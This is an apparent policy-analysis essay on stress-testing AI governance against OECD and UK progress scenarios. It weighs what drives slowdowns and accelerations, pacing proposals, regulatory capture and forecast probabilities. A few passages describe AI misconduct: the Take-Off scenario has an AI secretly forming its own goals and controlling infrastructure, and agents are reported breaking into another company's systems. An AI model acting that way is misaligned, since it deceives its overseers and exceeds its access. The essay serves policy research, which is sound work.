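A test that varied only the speed of progress could miss both problems. If the official running it assumed that companies kept control of their models, the safeguards would pass in the slow trajectory, and if the official assumed that people mostly kept their jobs, the retraining scheme would pass in the middle trajectory. The official might make these assumptions without noticing.

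The Department of Health and Social Care went further when it adapted the UK set. It assumed high capability and focused on the other factors, such as how the health system would use AI and whether Britain would build its own or buy it. That fits the objection well, but it leaves out the slow scenarios, in which a health service might wait for AI that does not arrive in time.

### What a single axis is good for

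The objection shows that speed is not enough, but not every scenario set needs to vary six factors. Hobbs and colleagues intended their set as a common starting point for governments, so it has to be simple enough for many different people to use. Giving each of the UK's five other factors two outcomes would turn the four trajectories into 128 scenarios, more than any ministry is going to test a policy against.

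A single axis also makes technical claims easier to check. In 2030, researchers will be able to test whether AI can do a month of professional work by itself. The Transformation Economy scenario will be harder to assess if AI develops as described but unemployment does not, because it combines claims about technology, companies and the labour market. Keeping the claims about AI separate lets computer scientists review them without endorsing a theory of wages.

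Combining factors can also hide why a policy fails. Take-Off is the only UK scenario with a capability score above 3, and it also has the lowest security score. Its leading AI system has secretly developed its own goals and controls critical infrastructure. If a policy fails only in Take-Off, an official cannot tell whether it failed because AI was so capable or because AI was working against its operators. To find out, the official would need a scenario in which AI is equally capable but secure, and the set does not include one.

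The set also has no scenario with high capability and low adoption. Adoption is at least 4 in all three scenarios where capability is 3 or more, and no higher than 3 in the other two. The UK government says its scenarios generally assume that higher capability will bring higher adoption, because people find more uses for reliable systems and trust them more. It adds that adoption could lag behind capability if access is limited or if laws, organisations and culture get in the way, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs.

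The first UK set included one future in which very capable AI existed but people made relatively little use of it. In that scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, GO-Science scored capability at 5 and use at only 2. The 2026 team merged it into Take-Off, where adoption is 4. The merger made sense in other ways, since both scenarios were about advanced AI that people could not fully control. But it removed the only future that combined high capability with low use, which matters to a government that is counting on AI for economic growth.

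More axes do not guarantee a better test. Five scenarios cover very few of the possible combinations of six factors, and the five chosen can still tie capability to adoption, which separate axes were meant to prevent.

A practical compromise is to start with the four trajectories and add the factor most likely to change the result for the policy being tested. A cybersecurity agency could run each trajectory once with powerful open-weight models and once without them, which makes eight cases. A labour ministry could instead compare fast and slow adoption, including slow adoption of very capable AI. The UK government allows for something similar by listing its three capability trajectories separately, so that departments can build their own scenarios on them. If the added factor doesn't change the result in any of the four trajectories, the department can drop it and try another.

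## Why the cause of a slowdown or acceleration matters

A capability curve shows how fast AI improves but not why, and the right policy often depends on the reason. A government can do little about a stall that occurs because researchers have run out of ideas, but legislators can end a stall caused by the government's own rules by changing those rules. Hobbs and colleagues list several possible causes for each trajectory, but a test that uses only the curve does not distinguish between them.

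Quite different causes can produce almost the same curve. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that computation per dollar grows 1.5-fold each year, spending on chips grows 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms grows threefold. Together these multiply "effective compute" by about 11 a year. If spending stopped growing, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year. If algorithms stopped improving instead, it would grow 3.75-fold. The number of doublings per year would fall by 38% in the first case and 45% in the second, and it would be hard to distinguish the two using benchmarks. The real falls could be larger, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

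### What could cause a stall

Hobbs and colleagues point out that if current methods reach their limits, investment and public acceptance could both stay high. Companies would keep building data centres while they looked for a better method, and whoever found one could apply it to all that hardware at once. The UK government warns that slow progress could leave institutions "surprised" by a later breakthrough. A safety agency could spend less on testing new models, since they would add few capabilities, but it should keep the specialists who would have to assess a breakthrough. Countries behind the frontier would catch up and then meet the same limit, unless one of them found the new method first.

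A shortage of compute or energy would probably end more gradually, because power stations and chip factories take years to build. Countries with plenty of compute and energy would gain on the leader. A safety agency might need more money even though progress at the frontier had slowed. In the UK's Open Frontier scenario, for example, conflict in East Asia restricts the supply of chips. Businesses therefore turn to open-weight models that need less compute, and criminals use them too.

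A fall in investment has a more direct effect on safety. In Slow Burn, the market for AI companies drops in 2028, and the resulting cutbacks limit safety research. A public agency would have to replace some of that work while the economy was weak. Frontier developers also turn to applications and industrial production, which suits China's strengths and makes it more likely to overtake the US. The data centres would remain, so progress could resume fairly quickly once investors returned.

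A company that slows down by choice can reassign staff to safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. The company moved people to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. This delay could look the same on a capability chart as one caused by a lack of money.

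Public caution could also slow AI, though only if it changes what companies or legislators do. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polling in which 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think too slowly. The president can still veto restrictions, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Opinion can have more immediate effects locally. In Chile, for example, concerns about water temporarily halted a data centre project. Public worry would make it easier for a safety agency to get funding, but developers might move to countries where people worried less. A stall caused by public caution could end when the public mood changed, perhaps because a rival country was visibly benefiting from AI.

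Regulation is the only cause that would itself create work for the agency, which would have to inspect developers and detect cheating. Regulation by one government can also let foreign rivals overtake the companies it holds back, whereas a technical limit stops everyone at about the same level.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind the leader and initially gets 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. But compute doubles every six months, even during a pause, so if both sides paused for two years, a follower that then secretly resumed development would close the same gap in 5.7 months. Gan chose these numbers as an illustration, not as estimates, but the mechanism is plausible wherever developers keep buying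 chips during a pause. A slowdown caused by a collapse in investment would leave much less unused compute for a restart.

A finance ministry that cut the safety agency's budget whenever progress stalled would therefore often be making a mistake.

### What could cause an acceleration

If AI accelerates because developers use more compute, governments should be able to anticipate it. Large data centres take time to build and use a lot of electricity, and few companies can afford them. Export controls on chips can slow a rival, and a safety agency can work out in advance which companies to watch.

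A new algorithm gives less warning because it can improve what developers get from the chips they already have, and it can spread through publications, job moves or theft. It would also make rules based on compute less effective. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer can match a given model two years later with a ninth of the compute. A law that covered only training runs above a fixed amount of compute would then not apply to some models as capable as those it was written to cover.

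If AI systems speed up AI research, the acceleration happens inside companies before they release anything. Rules on public release would apply too late, so an agency would need access to the companies' internal models and staff who could judge how much those models were contributing to the research. The leading company might also pull further ahead if it kept its best model to itself, whereas a leaked algorithm would help its competitors.

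AI systems already do some of this work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its systems. It also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick, who said in September that Google was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. Companies have an interest in appearing advanced, and the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how fast AI development is moving, since experiments can still be the bottleneck.

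METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in pace is stronger evidence. The Straits Times attributes the faster pace to help from AI, but a before-and-after comparison alone cannot separate that help from the effects of more compute or better human ideas. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says AI cannot yet build its successor without people but may be able to soon.

Genewein and colleagues also write that the automation of AI research "has only just begun". In theory, self-improvement could produce runaway growth like the OECD's accelerated curve. They expect practical obstacles to slow any such growth and make the curve S-shaped, but the point at which it would slow is unknown.

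Automated research doesn't guarantee acceleration. In the UK's Augmented Growth scenario, AI agents do a large share of AI research, but shortages of compute and good data keep progress on the middle trajectory. In Take-Off, automated research sets off rapid improvement. To tell which was happening, an agency would have to measure how much faster the research was going, as well as how much of it AI was doing.

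### When a policy changes the trajectory

When officials test a policy against fixed trajectories, they assume that the policy does not affect how fast AI improves. That assumption is reasonable for a retraining scheme in one country, but it fails for a policy meant to slow AI down, because that policy is one of the causes of the trajectory.

The UK government leaves its own interventions out of its scenarios. If a scenario already included a successful British safety law, officials testing that law against it would count the benefits twice or conclude that the law was unnecessary. Leaving interventions out also lets departments with competing proposals test them against the same scenarios. The omission makes the scenarios only slightly less accurate about capability, because American and Chinese companies develop most frontier systems. The US government would lose more accuracy by leaving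 out its own actions.

The rule is hard to apply consistently, even for Britain. In Augmented Growth, allies including the Five Eyes nations have agreed on shared safety standards. Britain is one of the five, so the scenario seems to assume a British policy. A minister could not use it to test whether Britain should sign such an agreement, because in the scenario Britain already has.

In its guidance, the government asks officials to consider whether their proposal makes certain scenarios more likely. It also recommends backcasting, which means choosing a preferred future and working backwards to the steps that would lead there. But the scenarios don't specify how much a given intervention would change the speed of AI progress, so officials have to supply that estimate.

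A policy can also change what governments observe without changing development much. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Anyone who tracked only public models could have mistaken these delays for slower technical progress. This could happen again, since Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models.

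### The 2026 proposals to slow development

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and eventually more than 1,200.

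Officials can test this request against the OECD's four trajectories in the ordinary way, because developing the tools would not in itself slow AI. The tools would be of little use in a stall and might be very useful in an acceleration. Using them would change the trajectory, so officials could not test that decision in the same way.

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, while President Trump dismissed the calls.

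Amodei followed this in November with an outline for legislation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the legislation would require companies to assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. Regulators could block models that posed unacceptable risks, and outside evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. An agency would limit capabilities rather than compute, setting thresholds that developers could not pass without matching improvements in safety.

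The outline also includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers can use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Safety research would be exempt, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that self-improvement might take only six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, so a 14-day wait for each generation would add 12 weeks in total. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. Amodei thinks American companies rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months, so these longer waits would add up to at least as much time as that lead. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because developers could continue their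 research with older models during each wait.

The effect of a 90-day wait would depend on how fast AI was already improving. It would lengthen a six-month development cycle by half, but it would make a one-month cycle four times as long. The wait would therefore slow progress most under acceleration, the trajectory that worries Amodei most, and very little in a stall.

The 90-day wait cannot be tested properly against a fixed accelerated curve, because it could slow the progress that the curve assumes. Suppose that each new model doubles the time horizon and that developers need it to build the next. The wait would then keep the doubling time at about three months or more, but on the OECD's accelerated curve the doubling time falls below three months in early 2029. If officials kept to that curve, the wait would appear to have drawbacks but no effect on AI progress. If they switched to the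 OECD's slow trajectory, they would be assuming that the wait had worked. They need to compare the same future with and without the wait, using an explicit estimate of how much the wait slows AI.

*AI 2040* makes such a comparison. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published the scenario in July 2026 as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments. Under Plan A, the group's preferred policy, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Companies publish all their AI research, which allows dozens of other companies around the world to catch up with the frontier.

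Gan describes the pause at the centre of Plan A, which would hold AI development at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040. Each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies would train models only in audited facilities. Even under this plan to slow AI, capabilities would therefore reach, by 2035, at least roughly the level of the OECD's accelerated scenario for 2030.

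The group wrote out the plan year by year because it thinks many AI policies look weaker once someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. Writing out the details can expose missing steps, such as how one country would notice a hidden data centre in another. But a story in which governments adopt the plan successfully but imperfectly is weak evidence about what would happen if one of them cheated.

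In Gan's example, keeping to a pause is in both countries' interest for only 18.9 months. After that, growing compute leaves too little time to respond to a secret breakout at a cost both would accept. Verified safety research by both sides extends the period to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. Plan A needs 60 months. Its open research could make monitoring cheaper, but it would also bring the countries closer together, which shortens the time to respond in Gan's model. The plan might still work with better verification or different national priorities, but it should not depend on a pause staying as stable as it was on the first day.

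Restraint by one country has other problems. Gan finds that some domestic rules reduce the leader's own risk of catastrophe but raise the global risk, because the follower catches up when AI is already very capable. Lifland (2026), writing on behalf of the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it will take many years of slower progress to make the risks very small, far longer than the American lead allows. He therefore wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by negotiations with China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

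### The regulatory capture objection

Critics suspect that companies want these rules for their own benefit. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry influences its regulator enough to turn the rules to its advantage, for example by making it too expensive for new competitors to enter. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he predicted that compulsory testing before release would leave models in a queue while China moved ahead.

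Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes Sacks's September argument that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow its progress without anyone's permission. He concludes that if they make their preferred regulation a condition of slowing down, they are seeking regulatory capture.

The companies have shown that they can take some steps alone. Anthropic delayed its next model, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. But Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, which casts doubt on the claim of a duopoly. Each company may want all of them to slow down but be unwilling to do so alone. That is a real reason to want a common rule, even if they also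 hope to profit from it.

Whether a rule would entrench the leading companies depends on its details. Compulsory audits favour companies that can afford large legal and safety teams. Amodei would apply the rules only to frontier companies, which spares small firms until they approach the frontier. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, thinks this would let the incumbents write the rules and keep others out. The waiting period would hinder a leading company by stopping it from using its best model while companies with weaker models catch up. Amodei's outline would also leave developers liable for the harm they cause, although Sacks had accused developers of wanting regulation to replace that liability.

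Plan A is even harder to explain as an attempt by the leading companies to gain an advantage, since it would make them publish their research and help dozens of competitors. But it would give governments much more power over AI, which raises Le Pogam's other objection, that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down.

An official cannot tell whether a plan would reduce risk by looking at its supporters' motives. The official can check whether the plan could lead to capture by asking, in each scenario, how many companies remain at the frontier and who decides what they may build. A plan might slow AI as intended and still leave two companies in control of the market, as in the UK's Transformation Economy scenario.

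## Whether the scenarios should carry probabilities

A stress test may show that a policy works if AI progress slows or continues, but fails if progress stalls or accelerates. Whether to adopt the policy then depends partly on how likely a stall or an acceleration is. Neither the OECD nor the UK government attaches probabilities to its scenarios, so users have to judge the likelihoods themselves. Climate scientists argued over the same omission in 2001, and much of what they said applies to AI.

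### The case for leaving them out

There are two arguments against giving the scenarios probabilities. The first is that experts know too little about AI in 2030 to give meaningful numbers. The second is that users who see numbers will plan for the most likely scenario and neglect the others. That would defeat the purpose of the scenarios, which is to make people consider futures they would otherwise ignore.

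Hobbs and colleagues argue against assigning probabilities mainly because too little is known. The experts they consulted disagreed widely, had little confidence in their own predictions, and thought unforeseen developments might overturn them. The UK government also objects on principle, distinguishing risk from uncertainty and holding that neither more data nor calculated probabilities can resolve uncertainty.

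Partial ignorance doesn't rule out assigning probabilities to the scenarios. A doctor who cannot tell whether a patient will recover may still know that recovery is more likely than not. Data from 2026 also resolved part of the uncertainty, by ruling out a plateau at the 2025 level in software and mathematics. A better objection than ignorance is that experts' numbers may be biased as well as vague. Todd found that most recent forecasters expected too little progress, though he could show this only because they had given numbers.

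In a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn planners against settling on comfortable futures that merely seem probable. Defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to prepare for advanced AI the same way. Planners would pick scenarios that are plausible, would matter a great deal, and that governments have not adequately prepared for.

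But deciding which scenarios are plausible enough to include requires a rough judgement of probability, even when authors decline to give probabilities. The OECD's set has no scenario in which superintelligence arrives within weeks of publication, presumably because that seemed too unlikely for governments to spend time on.

### The case for putting them in

Supporters of probabilities argue that a government choosing among costly policies needs some idea of the odds, because a safeguard worth adopting if acceleration has a 20% chance may not be worth adopting at 1%. They add that users who are given no odds will supply their own, often without noticing, and that nobody will examine those odds. Many users will drift towards 25% for each scenario, because four scenarios printed side by side look equally likely.

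If one policy does best in every scenario, policymakers can choose it without knowing which scenario is most likely. Few budget decisions are that easy, though, and a department that can afford only one of two precautions needs some way to weigh them against each other.

Equal weights are a poor default because they depend on how the scenarios divide up the future, not on evidence about AI. Equal weights on the OECD's four scenarios give 25% each to a stall, a slowdown and an acceleration. Equal weights on the UK's five scenarios, two of which are slow, give 40% to slow progress, 20% to take-off and nothing to a stall.

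### What the OECD and the UK imply about likelihood

The OECD paper contains some evidence on likelihood. When Hobbs and colleagues asked experts what performance they expected in 2030, the answers matched the slow and continued trajectories. All the experts considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some thought AI could reach the accelerated scenario or even superintelligence by 2030, some doubted it would match human abilities for decades, and some considered a halt plausible.

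A user who read that passage would have reason to favour the two middle scenarios. But it comes near the end of the main text, and the executive summary mentions only the experts' uncertainty and their agreement that no scenario could be discounted. Nor can users derive probabilities from the passage, because none of the eight interview questions asked for one. Two experts who both expect continued progress might differ widely on the chance of acceleration, with one putting it at 2% and the other at 30%.

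The UK government excludes likelihoods from the scope of its work, but many of its findings include them. It writes that AI systems will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030, and it expects the frontier market to remain highly concentrated. It therefore seems to consider the wide competition in its Open Frontier scenario unlikely, although it presents that scenario on the same terms as the other four. British intelligence analysts use a yardstick that defines "likely" as a 55% to 75% chance, and applying it to findings like these would make them easier to use.

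### Asking experts for numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute does ask for numerical forecasts, in monthly surveys of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at frontier AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

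One early question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of the jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it outperforms every freelance software engineer and writes books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. AI counts as able to do something only if it does it about as cheaply and reliably as a person.

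The average expert's answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. Murphy and colleagues first presented these figures as probabilities, but the experts had been asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match. Bouchard (2025) quotes the question in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* and compares it to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

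The share of a panel that an expert expects to choose a scenario can be very different from the probability the expert gives that scenario. In an example adapted from titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, so the expert should answer 36% when asked what share of the panel will choose "rapid".

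The institute has since corrected its text, and in the version that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, the average expert predicts that 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute also defended the design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas a vote can be scored. That is a good reason to ask about the vote, and titotal suggests asking for the plain probability as well. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question, so the published averages probably mix predicted vote shares with probabilities in unknown proportions.

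Bouchard originally complained that the lowest option, slow progress, still includes robots that can unload a dishwasher in some homes, and that the lack of an option for stagnation may have pushed answers towards faster progress. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that the slow option also covers anything slower, because panellists pick the best match. He added that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

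Users of the OECD's scenarios can't apply LEAP's probabilities to them, because "slow" means different things in the two sets. LEAP's slow scenario implies a software time horizon of roughly eight hours, which is closer to the OECD's stall (4.6 hours) than to its slowdown (58 hours). But LEAP's slow scenario also has robots that can unload a dishwasher. The OECD uses that task as its example of level 4 in physical manipulation, which robots reach only if progress accelerates. The comparison is rough, because LEAP's robots need a consistent environment and occasional help.

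*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures from a separate survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The survey used similar scenarios and asked each respondent for probabilities that add up to 100%. Respondents still had to predict the judgment of a panel of experts, but they gave the probability that the panel would consider each scenario the best match, rather than each scenario's share of the votes.

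| Group | Respondents | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 401 | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The survey also included 52 AI experts from industry and policy, who likewise considered rapid progress the least likely. Individual forecasts varied widely around the averages. A quarter of the AI experts gave slow progress a chance of 16.5% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The respondents may not be typical, since the survey took about eight hours and only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted completed it.

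The table also shows why some people fear attaching probabilities to the scenarios. Economists rate moderate progress as the most likely scenario but give it a less than even chance, so by their estimate a ministry that planned only for that scenario would probably be wrong.

These probabilities are already old, and those for rapid progress are probably now too low, at least for the parts of the scenario that don't involve robots. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median LEAP expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

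### The climate precedent

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. The panel gave them no probabilities and described them all as equally sound. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* the following year. He argued that policymakers had to know how likely dangerous warming was, and that if the experts did not estimate the odds, people who knew less would. He also showed that the apparent chance of passing a given temperature depended heavily on which scenarios and climate models one combined.

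Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated observations, but the future happens only once. Population, technology and economic growth also depend on one another, so nobody can draw values for them independently. They feared that expert probabilities would hide the uncertainty behind false precision.

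Within weeks, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper published a probability range for warming in *Science*, calculated by treating the scenarios as equally likely. They stated this assumption openly, but it was the one Schneider had expected people to make.

The later dispute concerned one pathway, RCP8.5, which came from a newer set of scenarios and described very high emissions. Its developers placed it near the top of the range for a world without climate policy, but many researchers called it "business as usual", as though it were the expected outcome. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that it required an implausible growth in coal use, and that researchers who used it should label it an unlikely worst case. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended it the same year, arguing that it had closely matched total emissions since 2005.

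According to Dayboro Weather Research's *The Quiet Revision, Part Two* (2026), climate scientists have retired the successor to RCP8.5. The retired scenario had 7,380 billion tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide by 2100, compared with 3,438 billion in the worst case of the new set of scenarios.

The precedent supports Schneider's claim that users assign their own probabilities when none are given, and that they don't always treat the scenarios as equally likely. It is weaker evidence that published probabilities would have been accurate, since experts in 2000 would have had to anticipate both China's coal boom and the fall in the price of solar power. But even without an accurate probability, a prominent label calling RCP8.5 "unlikely" might have been enough to prevent the confusion.

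A similar problem arose in AI at the other end of the range, where the OECD's stall scenario soon went out of date. If the scenarios had carried dated probabilities, somebody would at least have been responsible for lowering the probability of a stall.

### Two errors of judgement

Anyone who assigns probabilities to scenarios, openly or not, is prone to two well-known mistakes. One is the conjunction error, which is judging a detailed story to be more likely than a bare outline of it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1983 with professional forecasters. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. They asked another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability,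 even though the longer story can't happen without the shorter one also happening.

Readers can make the same mistake with the UK's Take-Off scenario. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of surpassing experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030. If it does, suppose there is a 30% chance that the leading system secretly develops its own goals and, if that happens too, a 50% chance that it controls critical infrastructure. The chance of all three is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 3%. A reader who finds the story convincing may well give it a higher probability, because each detail helps to explain the next. LEAP partly avoids this problem by asking which scenario is the best match, since a scenario can be the best match even if some of its details turn out wrong.

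The other mistake is the unpacking error. When people estimate the parts of an outcome separately, the estimates usually add up to more than an estimate of the whole. Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students what proportion of American deaths were due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average answers added up to 73%.

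The OECD's variants could have this effect. An official might give acceleration a 20% chance, but when asked in turn about the main accelerated scenario, the AGI variant and the superintelligence variant, answer 12%, 8% and 6%. These add up to 26%, although the official has learned nothing new.

Both errors give too much probability to whichever part of the future the scenarios describe most fully. An official can limit them by first dividing 100% among the four trajectories, without their stories, and then dividing each trajectory's share among its stories. Leaving out the numbers does not prevent either error, since a vivid scenario can dominate a workshop even if nobody gives it a probability.

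### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI scenario of recent years, takes nearly the opposite approach to the OECD's. It tells one story, with two alternative endings, about a fictional company that builds superhuman AI, in instalments that cover a few months each. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its stated goal is "predictive accuracy", and it includes many figures that others can check.

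Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote AI 2027, have since graded its forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February they estimated that the measurable quantities were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence, which AI 2027 places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The OECD's range is too wide to grade in this way.

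A single scenario can also be misread. Many readers took the title to mean that the group expected superhuman AI in 2027, and in November 2025 the group added a note to correct them. At publication, the group considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. For example, someone might give 10% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027 itself and 70% to the decades afterwards, with no later year above 10%. 2027 would then be the most likely year, even though they put a 70% chance on AI arriving later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by the co-author Scott Alexander, suggests thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means about a one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly.

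The AI Futures Project also revises its forecasts. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the forecasts slightly earlier. The ability to update them is a strength of numerical forecasts, but the story in *AI 2027* has not changed. A minister who read it in 2025 and nothing since would remember the vivid story but not know that its dates had been revised.

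### Ranges, conditional forecasts and users' own weights

There are several compromises between four unweighted scenarios and a single story with dates attached. The simplest is to give ranges. An expert panel might put the probability of acceleration at 10% to 30%, which is informative while still reflecting the panel's uncertainty. A precaution that is worthwhile whenever acceleration has at least a 5% chance would be justified anywhere in that range. If the precaution is worthwhile only above 20%, the government can't decide from the range alone, but it knows it needs to find out whether the probability exceeds 20%. Ranges also make it harder to single out one scenario as the official forecast.

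Conditional forecasts let experts estimate what would follow from slow or rapid AI progress without predicting how fast progress will be, which is the question they find hardest. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median LEAP expert predicted that Americans would report $46 billion in cybercrime losses for 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The corresponding probabilities of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 were 0.08% and 1%.

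Users can combine such forecasts with their own odds. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress 80% would expect cybercrime losses of about $51 billion. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 50% increases the expected losses to $58 billion and roughly doubles the risk of catastrophe, from 0.26% to 0.54%. This calculation is crude because it ignores moderate progress and averages medians, but it shows that a dispute over the odds can matter far more for one ministry than for another.

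Conditional forecasts can also show why experts disagree. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would improve. Even if a finance ministry knew the exact probabilities of the OECD's four trajectories, most of that disagreement would remain.

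Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that a conditional forecast doesn't give the effect of a policy. Worlds in which AI advances rapidly may also have laxer regulation or fiercer competition between countries, which might cause part of the extra cybercrime. A government that slowed AI down could not count on saving the full $24 billion. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to ask how different investments or diplomatic choices would change the trajectory itself.

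The remaining option is for users to assign their own weights and revise them as evidence arrives. Suppose a department gives slow progress 30%, continued progress 50% and acceleration 20%. A year later, METR reports a doubling time of five months. The department judges that this result had a 5% chance if progress was slowing, 20% if it was continuing and 40% if it was accelerating. It multiplies each weight by the matching chance to get 1.5, 10 and 8, then rescales these to total 100%, which gives new weights of about 8%, 51% and 41%. The weight on acceleration has roughly doubled, but continued progress is still the most likely.

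Letting a department set its own probabilities suits one that knows its policy area, but it also lets the department choose odds that favour the policy it already wants. To prevent this, officials can record their probabilities before they see how the policy performs, and explain any large departure from the forecasts of an outside panel such as LEAP. They also have to translate the panel's scenarios into their own, or they will repeat the mistake of treating two different meanings of "slow" as one. The OECD could do much of this work for departments by asking a larger group of experts for probabilities on its own four trajectories, then publishing the spread of answers, with a date, separately from the scenarios.

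## How to test a governance or safety design across the set

A stress test can show officials how to repair a policy that fails in some scenarios, whether or not the scenarios have probabilities. If two policies fail in different scenarios, officials also need a rule for choosing between them, and the usual rules can lead to opposite choices.

### The procedure

Suppose a finance ministry wants a person to approve every payment over £1,000 that an AI agent makes. Officials first write down the aim, which is to prevent fraud and expensive mistakes, and then list what must be true for the rule to work. The approver must have time to look at each payment and must understand what it is for, and the agent must not split a large payment into small ones.

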